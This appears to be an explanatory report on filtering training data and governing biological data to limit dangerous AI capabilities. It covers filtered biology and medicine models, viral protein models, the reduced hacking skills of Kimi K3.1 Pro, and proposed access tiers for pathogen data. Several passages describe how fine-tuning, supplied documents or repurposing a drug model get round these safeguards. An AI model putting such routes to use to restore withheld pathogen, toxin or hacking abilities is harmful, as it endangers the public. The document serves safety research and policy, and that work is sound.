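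A model can score 46% on the standard multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the team also used a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this harder version. They showed no loss on tests of common sense or of general knowledge outside biology.

Fan and colleagues removed a similar share of text with almost no effect, probably because they selected it by owner and the same facts remained on other sites. O'Brien and colleagues removed text about a subject wherever it appeared, which also removed most of the other sources of the same facts.

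The filtered models were also slow to learn the missing material later, even with as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, over ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much training in absolute terms. They think getting good data may be the bigger obstacle for anyone trying to reverse the filtering, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise.

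Fine-tuning can also undo a safeguard by accident. Companies often fine-tune an open-weight model on their own documents, and the team imitated this by training on Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores on the biological questions did not change, while the leading alternative to filtering, which scrambles how a finished model processes a subject, quickly stopped working.

One attempt to improve on filtering failed. The team had an AI model rewrite the documents that had supplied the keywords, filling them with false information, and expected a model trained on the new versions to learn errors. Instead, the trained model's scores on the biological questions often rose. The fake documents may have made it familiar enough with the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

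### Knowledge supplied later

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When they included the relevant summary with each question, the filtered and unfiltered models all did well, because filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read and reason.

A filtered model with access to a search engine could therefore look up much of what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search engine without the model, so the model might add little. But it could still help if understanding the pages is harder than finding them. Combining filtering with the scrambling method made the models much worse at using supplied text, but no combination withstood every attack the team tried.

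This weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own computers. Vaccine researchers need some of the same knowledge as people planning an attack, so the company could train a single filtered model and connect it to a specialist database only when a trusted user is logged in. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to restrict the dangerous knowledge to trusted users. The developer confines it to a small set of parameters during training, and can then delete those parameters from the public version.

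### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents is crude. A history of the First World War might include two paragraphs on treating infected wounds, and to keep the model from learning that medicine, the developer would have to remove the history too. Even short passages can teach a model a skill, as when OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens from the training data. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping biology, the most closely related subject.

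Their classifier decides whether each token is medical by looking at the words on both sides, since "virus" can mean a pathogen or a malicious program. In the milder version, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. The stronger version replaces them with a blank placeholder. For any given loss of medical knowledge, token filtering reduced the model's knowledge of biology less than document filtering did.

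The largest models had 1.8 billion parameters. When trained on the filtered data, they scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did not do noticeably worse in subjects outside biology and medicine. Their written answers to health questions were often nonsense, including one that began by saying bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown:

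compute slowdown = computing power used to train the filtered model / computing power an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, the slowdown was over 7,000 with the stronger form of token filtering and around 30 with document filtering. The token-filtered model predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Under the scaling rule of Hoffmann and colleagues, parameters and tokens shrink by the same factor, here about 84, so the equivalent unfiltered model would have about 21 million parameters. The equivalent for document filtering would have about 330 million.

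The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the figure of 30. It seems to depend on extrapolating a trend to models with fewer than 61 million parameters, the size of the smallest models in the main experiment.

If the computing power of the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, a 7,000-fold slowdown puts a model about five and a half years behind in the filtered subject, and a 30-fold slowdown puts it about two years behind. These estimates assume that results from small models apply to the largest ones. The delay affects only developers who choose to filter.

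Filtering became more effective as the models grew, because unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than filtered ones. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a good deal from the few examples that a filter misses. The best classifier disagreed with 11% of the reference labels, and when the researchers deliberately added a few more errors, filtering became much less effective. A stricter threshold catches more medical text but also removes more of the useful text.

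Nobody has published a similar comparison on a model as large as those that leading companies sell. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on pretraining data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback.

Developers may be able to make a capability harder to restore by training against it as well as filtering the data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training of a 1-billion-parameter model on filtered text with steps that made it worse at predicting medical text. Bringing this model up to an unfiltered model's level on medical papers took over 20 times as much medical text as it did for a model trained only on filtered text. The method also made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text they wanted to keep, although this trade-off became more favourable in larger models.

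### Viruses and biological models

Some AI models learn from protein or genome sequences much as chatbots learn from text. Biologists use these models to design useful proteins, but the models could also help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Developers usually publish the models' parameters, so they can't rely on monitoring users to prevent misuse.

Filtering has become the usual safeguard for these models. ESM3's developers left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for its open version. That version became much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but hardly any worse with other proteins. Evo 2 was trained on genomes, and its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The effect of that exclusion is harder to judge because there is no unfiltered version of Evo 2 to compare it with.

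Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison with an older protein model, ESM-2. They trained versions of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data, and tested how well each ranked mutations by their effect. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0 on average. The table shows how much the score rose between the smallest model and the largest.

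| Proteins in the test | Gain without filtering | Gain with viral proteins removed |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other | 0.232 | 0.231 |

Making the filtered models larger improved their performance on non-viral proteins nearly as much as usual, but on viral proteins only about a third as much. But a single family of viruses accounted for most of this difference, and some other families showed almost none.

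A narrow filter achieved much of what a broad one did. In a model with 650 million parameters, removing just the proteins of viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the collection) had 63% as much effect on predicting viral sequences as removing 4.8% of the collection. Filtering out some viral families also had little effect on the model's performance on the others, so it evidently couldn't predict a family's proteins well without examples from that family.

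Later training on public data has restored most of the lost ability in models of this kind. Maiwald and colleagues therefore conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard and may need to be combined with limits on who can get the models or the data.

### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. During training, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, though *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material scattered through the general training data and to security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks.

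Moonshot removed both before the release and kept the general programming material. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as saying it does not want its open releases to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the data left in solved 90.5% of tasks and the released version solved 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

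In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes found that K3 was fairly weak at hacking compared with the leading models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Three months later, its filtered successor could do more than twice as many of Moonshot's tasks as K3.

This experiment differed from the one in *Deep Ignorance* because Moonshot didn't train the model from scratch. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with far more training after pretraining. Any security material in K3's pretraining data would still have influenced the new model, so a model filtered from the start might have scored below 81%.

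But K3 had been through the same pretraining and solved only a third of the tasks. The jump to 81% came during later training, even though Moonshot had tried to remove security material from that training to limit the model's hacking ability. Practice at general programming either built the skill or taught the model to use what it had already read.

### Facts and skills

These results suggest that developers can withhold facts more easily than skills. The side effects of a rare drug appear in few documents, and a model can't deduce them from history or algebra. If a developer removes those documents from the training data, the model won't learn the side effects.

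Hacking is different because it draws on the same abilities as ordinary programming. Exploiting a flaw requires understanding what a program does rather than what its author intended, and so does fixing it. A developer could probably make a model poor at hacking by removing most code from its training data, but the model would also be poor at programming, and few customers would want it.

Skills such as programming are even harder to keep out of a model when its answers can be checked automatically, because the model can then learn by practice and needs few human examples, so there is little data to remove.

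*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them. Another open question in the paper is whether dangerous abilities can emerge from training data that a filter has correctly approved as harmless. Moonshot's experience suggests they can, although its filter may also have missed some security material.

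The amount of material to remove seems to matter less. Rathi and Radford largely removed medicine, even though it is an enormous subject. Bengio and colleagues also report that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower kinds of behaviour.

Facts and skills can also be hard to tell apart. The protein models needed data on particular viruses to predict the effects of mutations well, even though such prediction looks like a skill. A better test is whether a model could work out the removed information from the data that remains. The answer may change as models get better at reasoning, so a filter that works today could fail on a more capable model trained on the same text.

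Many dangerous tasks presumably require both facts and skills. Withholding the facts could stop a model that has all the skills from doing such a task, as long as nobody supplies the facts later.

### Does a model need to understand a danger?

One objection to filtering is that a model may mishandle dangers it doesn't know about. A model that has never learned about carbon monoxide may not warn a user against running a generator indoors. A model might also fail to refuse a harmful request because it doesn't recognise the harm.

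When researchers removed toxic text, such as abuse and insults, from pretraining data, the models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour, even after safety training. The researchers suggested that a model has to know what harmful behaviour looks like to avoid it.

Rathi and Radford found the opposite with medicine. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained with the stronger form of token filtering refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. Filtering whole documents worked badly, because that model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The model trained with the milder form of token filtering refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model.

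Their explanation is that the token-filtered model only has to detect unfamiliar words in a question. Recognising abuse is harder because it mostly consists of ordinary words, which appeared many times in harmless sentences in the model's training data.

O'Brien and colleagues explain the conflicting results in a similar way. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so a model that hasn't read them can't supply it. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model can pick up the tendency from almost anywhere. If they are right, developers should filter out dangerous facts but use other methods to prevent bad behaviour.

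Rathi and Radford's filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as unfiltered ones, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it answer some and refuse others. Refusing also takes less knowledge than giving good advice, so the model could learn to decline a question about carbon monoxide but couldn't explain why a generator should be run outside.

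## Can control over data slow some capabilities and speed others?

A developer that filters its own training data can't stop others from using the data it removed. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, but other researchers fine-tuned the public model on 110 viruses that infect humans. The fine-tuned model gained a modest ability to recognise variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). A rule on who may obtain such data would bind every developer, including those that would never filter their own.

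Researchers' rules for controlling data are most developed in biology, where restricting the models is already difficult. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading biological AI tools, in which 61.5% of the potentially dangerous ones were fully open-source. Anyone can run those tools, but new measurements of how viruses behave must still come from a laboratory.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

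*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) based on what an AI model could learn from the data. The higher levels mostly contain functional data, which measure what a virus does, such as how easily it spreads, rather than recording its genetic sequence alone.

| Level | What a model could learn | Who may use the data |
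|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users whose access the provider manages and logs |
| BDL-2 | How animal viruses survive, jump between species or escape detection | Users who have proved their identity |
| BDL-3 | How human viruses spread, cause illness, or resist immunity and treatment | Users with approval for a particular purpose |
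| BDL-4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms | As for BDL-3, with further screening beforehand |

At the top two levels, researchers would send their code to a secure research environment, a group of isolated computers that holds the data, instead of receiving a copy. Staff would check the results before releasing them. Researchers in England already study health records this way through a service called OpenSAFELY. Researchers could also train models inside the environment, but the operators would keep the parameters of any model trained on the most hazardous data there. Otherwise, people could get hazardous knowledge from the model without access to the data, much as models trained on face datasets stayed in use after the datasets were withdrawn.

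Nobody has yet shown that these environments can handle very large AI training runs, and small laboratories could not afford to build their own. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund a shared platform. They also propose an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would cover private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, get a decision by a guaranteed deadline and be able to appeal. These protections respond to complaints about the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, whose committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data.

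Scientists may also have little reason to cooperate. Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia sits on committees that decide academic promotions. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), he warns that most such committees reward openly released software and would give little credit for a tool with restricted access. They would probably treat restricted datasets the same way.

The proposal covers only newly created data. Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, says most of the data needed to train future biological models does not exist yet. She thinks trying to remove data already on the internet would probably fail and could harm public health systems that rely on it. But excluding existing data leaves a large gap. The US government regulates who may possess the most dangerous pathogens but not who may read their genetic sequences, and Judd (2026), in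 *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, notes that many of these sequences are freely available in GenBank, a public database. The levels would therefore not have prevented the fine-tuning of Evo 2. They could slow only capabilities that depend on unpublished measurements.

### Generalisation and outbreaks

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their plan assumes a model needs data closely related to what it is meant to predict. They expect functional data to matter most because cells and bodies are so complicated that a virus's genome alone is little help in predicting how it will spread. However, several models already predict some aspects of viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models can predict the rest from sequences too, restricting functional data will achieve little, and Bloomfield and colleagues say they would have to revise the levels. Maiwald and colleagues' protein models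 could not generalise between families of viruses, but larger ones might.

Restrictions could also do harm during an outbreak, when scientists most need to share data quickly. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), Turner doubts that officials could apply this exemption in time. Scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, and within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how the virus binds to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. An expert panel would have had to decide on the exemption before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

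The delay might have varied with the type of data. The genome would probably have been BDL-1, so vaccine companies could have obtained it through ordinary managed access. The studies of binding and immunity would have been BDL-3 or BDL-4, so a slow panel would have held them up. An exemption that took effect automatically when health authorities reported an outbreak would avoid the wait. But nobody could recall the data afterwards, so each outbreak would lead to the permanent release of functional data on a virus that had just proved dangerous.

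### Has anyone adopted the levels?

More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on such data at a 2025 conference, but no government or research funder appears to have adopted the levels by December 2026. Jassi Pannu, who helped design the levels, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that developers have to guess which viral data to leave out because no expert guidance exists.

The main American rule on dangerous biology, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, bans federal funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, for example by helping them spread. It has no data tiers, and it prohibits purely computational research only when a listed foreign person, institution or country of concern is involved. But the pathogen experiments are a likely source of BDL-4 data, so the policy may reduce how much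 of it scientists produce, without controlling who gets the data that already exists.

Other American measures target rival countries. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) describes export controls on advanced laboratory instruments, which the government introduced to keep adversaries from generating certain biological datasets. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that NIH has cut off access to particular genetic databases to keep them from China and other adversaries. These measures don't address misuse by someone inside the United States.

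In June 2026, members of both chambers of Congress introduced legislation that would make biological data a strategic national resource. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also want Congress to set up a central office to manage access to the data. The European Commission's draft Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, would require sellers of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA to check their customers, and would create an advisory group to monitor biological AI models.

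NIH could act without Congress by making the levels a condition of its grants, an option discussed in Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026), *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*. Because most high-tier data comes from the United States, an American rule would cover much of it even if other countries did nothing. But grant conditions would not bind companies that take no NIH money.

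### When can a control work?

Data is harder to control than most dangerous things. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) points out that using data doesn't use it up, anyone can copy it easily, its owners often can't keep others from using it, and AI can increasingly generate substitutes for it. The paper still sets out ways to control data through the people who produce, collect, sell and train on it. A producer could hide a canary token, a unique string of characters, in a dataset. If a model later reproduced the string, its developer would probably have trained it on that dataset. Developers could report what data they use, and data sellers could check who their customers are, as banks do.

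These difficulties suggest that a control could slow a capability if the data is scarce, expensive to recreate, held by few people, not yet public, and impossible to infer from other data. The table applies these conditions to four kinds of data that could contribute to dangerous capabilities. Its entries are rough judgements.

| Data | Scarce | Costly to recreate | Held by few | Not yet public | Can't be inferred |
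|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen function | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Future data only | Uncertain |
| Toxicity of chemicals | Only for rare poisons | Partly | No | Mostly no | Often no |
| Software vulnerabilities | No | No | No | Only undisclosed flaws | No |
| Records of persuasion | No | No | Only the largest collections | Partly | Probably no |

Pathogen function data comes closest to meeting the conditions. Producing it takes specialised laboratories and trained staff, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that a small number of laboratories hold most pathogen data. The last condition is the most likely to fail, since nobody knows how much future models will infer from public sequences. Automated laboratories could also make the measurements cheaper to repeat, so a control that works today might delay a capability by only a few years.

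Toxicity data is much harder to restrict because regulators and drug companies collect it to protect people, and a great deal of it is public. Chan and colleagues describe researchers who took a model for designing safe drugs and changed its goal from minimising toxicity to maximising it. Within hours, it produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, including known chemical agents and new ones. These were only predictions, and making a toxic molecule is much harder than predicting that it is toxic. But restricting toxicity data would also make safe drugs harder to design, because models need the same data to avoid toxic molecules.

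It is far too late to control data on software vulnerabilities. Public databases describe hundreds of thousands of known flaws, and the history of any open-source program shows how its programmers fixed its flaws. A model can also practise finding flaws and check automatically whether an attack works. Kimi K3.1 Pro remained good at hacking after its developer removed security material from its later training. Records of undisclosed flaws are scarce, but a capable model can search for such flaws itself.

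Persuasion leaves public records too. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their minds. Researchers at Cornell University released a collection of these discussions in 2016. The largest records are probably the private conversation logs of chatbot companies, and a privacy rule could keep companies from training on them. But a developer could pay people to argue with a model and report whether their opinions had changed. This would cost far less than running a virology laboratory and require no rare skills.

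Within general-purpose AI, the measures that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would probably work best on the specialist questions and answers that companies buy for the later stages of training. This data is new, expensive and unpublished, and a few large suppliers sell much of it. A supplier could, for example, refuse to sell detailed virology training material to an unknown customer. Refusing would be less effective against a rich AI company, which could hire virologists itself.

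### Copyright as an accidental brake

Copyright might slow dangerous capabilities by accident, because it restricts far more text than the Biosecurity Data Levels would. But it is poorly suited to that purpose because it doesn't protect facts. It restricts an article about the danger more tightly than much of the data that could contribute to it. A library database's catalogue entry for *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a companion article in *Science* by Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, forbids using the content with any AI tool, while anyone may train a model on the virus sequences in GenBank.

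Copyright also gives owners a reason to sell access, and a publisher licensing its archive usually considers the developer's offer rather than the model's future capabilities. The delay ends once the two sides agree on a price, as some record companies and AI developers have done.

Copyright would mainly slow developers who comply with it, rather than those who copy first and face lawsuits later. An infringement claim would hardly deter someone who planned to build a weapon. Strict rules could even help careless developers get ahead if careful developers are more likely to obey copyright law, although nobody has shown that they are.

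A strict copyright rule that every country enforced would slow general-purpose models everywhere. Some people might welcome the extra time to make AI safe, but experiments on protected text suggest that the rule would do least to slow hacking, one of the capabilities that governments worry about most. Models trained without protected text mainly lost everyday and specialist knowledge, and lost little of the programming ability that hacking depends on.

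### Paying for protective data first

Governments can also change which capabilities arrive first by paying for data that protective ones need. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) call the general idea *Differential Technology Development*. They argue that funders and regulators should try to delay technologies that increase risk and bring forward those that reduce it. Risk-reducing technologies include safety technologies, which make a risky technology less dangerous; defensive technologies, which limit the harm it does; and substitutes, which provide the same benefit at lower risk, as wind power does when it replaces coal.

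The strategy depends on timing. A vaccine that arrives two years before a new threat is much more valuable than one that arrives two years after it. The strategy also requires somebody to predict which technologies will reduce risk and to have some influence over when they appear. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible. The history of the Protein Data Bank supports their view that timing can be influenced, since AlphaFold 2 depended on data that no company would have paid for.

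Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's potential to improve biosecurity deserves at least as much attention as the threat it poses. Some of the data needed for such improvements would be of little use to an attacker. For instance, regular genetic sequencing of sewage shows which microbes a city normally has, so a model could learn to detect an unfamiliar one. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose long-term public funding for this kind of monitoring.

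The largest current attempt to speed up science with public data is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The programme, led by the US Department of Energy, is building a platform that connects government datasets with supercomputers, AI models and automated laboratories. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists more than 15 agencies that will contribute data, money or facilities. For example, the health department will supply data on childhood cancers, and the Department of Veterans Affairs will combine medical records with veterans' genetic data to detect disease earlier. By October 2026 the programme had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026).

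The Genesis Mission tries to accelerate almost everything, so it is not a clear example of differential technology development. Of the 18 challenges in the White House announcement, four concern health, two concern detecting or tracing biological and nuclear threats, and one would speed up the design of conventional and nuclear weapon components. Funders who wanted protective capabilities to come first would have to rank these aims, and the programme does not seem to have done so. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, criticised an earlier list of 26 challenges on similar grounds. It noted that the Manhattan Project, to which the executive order compares the mission, had only one goal.

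The programme has few scientific results so far, though a year is too short to judge it. The Department of Energy's summary of the first year describes new capabilities and partnerships but no discoveries. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that the mission would show progress during 2026 on preparing data for training AI. By November, Gil was also denying reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If the mission did take money from ordinary research, that research would produce fewer datasets, which would offset some of the mission's new ones.

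Older programmes have produced more results. UK Biobank has linked genetic data, medical records and scans from 500,000 volunteers, and Judd reports that researchers have published over 18,000 papers using it, including discoveries about how genes affect the brain in Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. However, we can't tell from the number of papers whether any AI capability arrived sooner. Judd adds that the United States has far more raw biological data than UK Biobank but keeps it in dozens of incompatible collections. Making these work together could help medical AI without any new experiments.

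### Data that helps both sides

Much of the data most useful for protection could also help an attacker. Scientists have measured how mutations in the COVID-19 virus's surface protein affect its ability to evade immunity. Vaccine designers need this data to make vaccines that keep working, but it could also help someone look for a more dangerous variant. Funding and publishing such data would speed up both uses.

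Judd warns that linking individually harmless datasets could let somebody work out a pathogen's characteristics or identify anonymous patients. A single national system would also be an attractive target for thieves. The Genesis Mission will have to deal with these risks, because one of its challenges is to integrate the country's "vast biological datasets" with AI models. Judd proposes a trial in which each agency keeps its own data. Most of the data would stay open, and approved researchers would analyse the sensitive part where it is stored.

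Secure research environments therefore make it possible to fund hazardous data while restricting access to it. A government could pay for measurements of a dangerous virus and let vaccine developers use them years before anyone else. Poorer countries might lose out, because their scientists may find it hardest to get approval. The rules would need to include these scientists, since a new virus could appear anywhere.

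Whether early access protects people depends on how defenders use the time. After a model suggests a vaccine design, the developer still has to run clinical trials and build factories. An attacker can skip the trials but has to make the virus, and AI has so far provided limited help with that. In a trial with 153 participants that Chan and colleagues cite, chatbots from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, although they helped modestly with some steps. In another study, novices were 4.16 times as accurate on entirely computer-based biological tasks with AI as with the internet alone. If AI becomes as helpful in the laboratory, defenders will have less time to use their early access.
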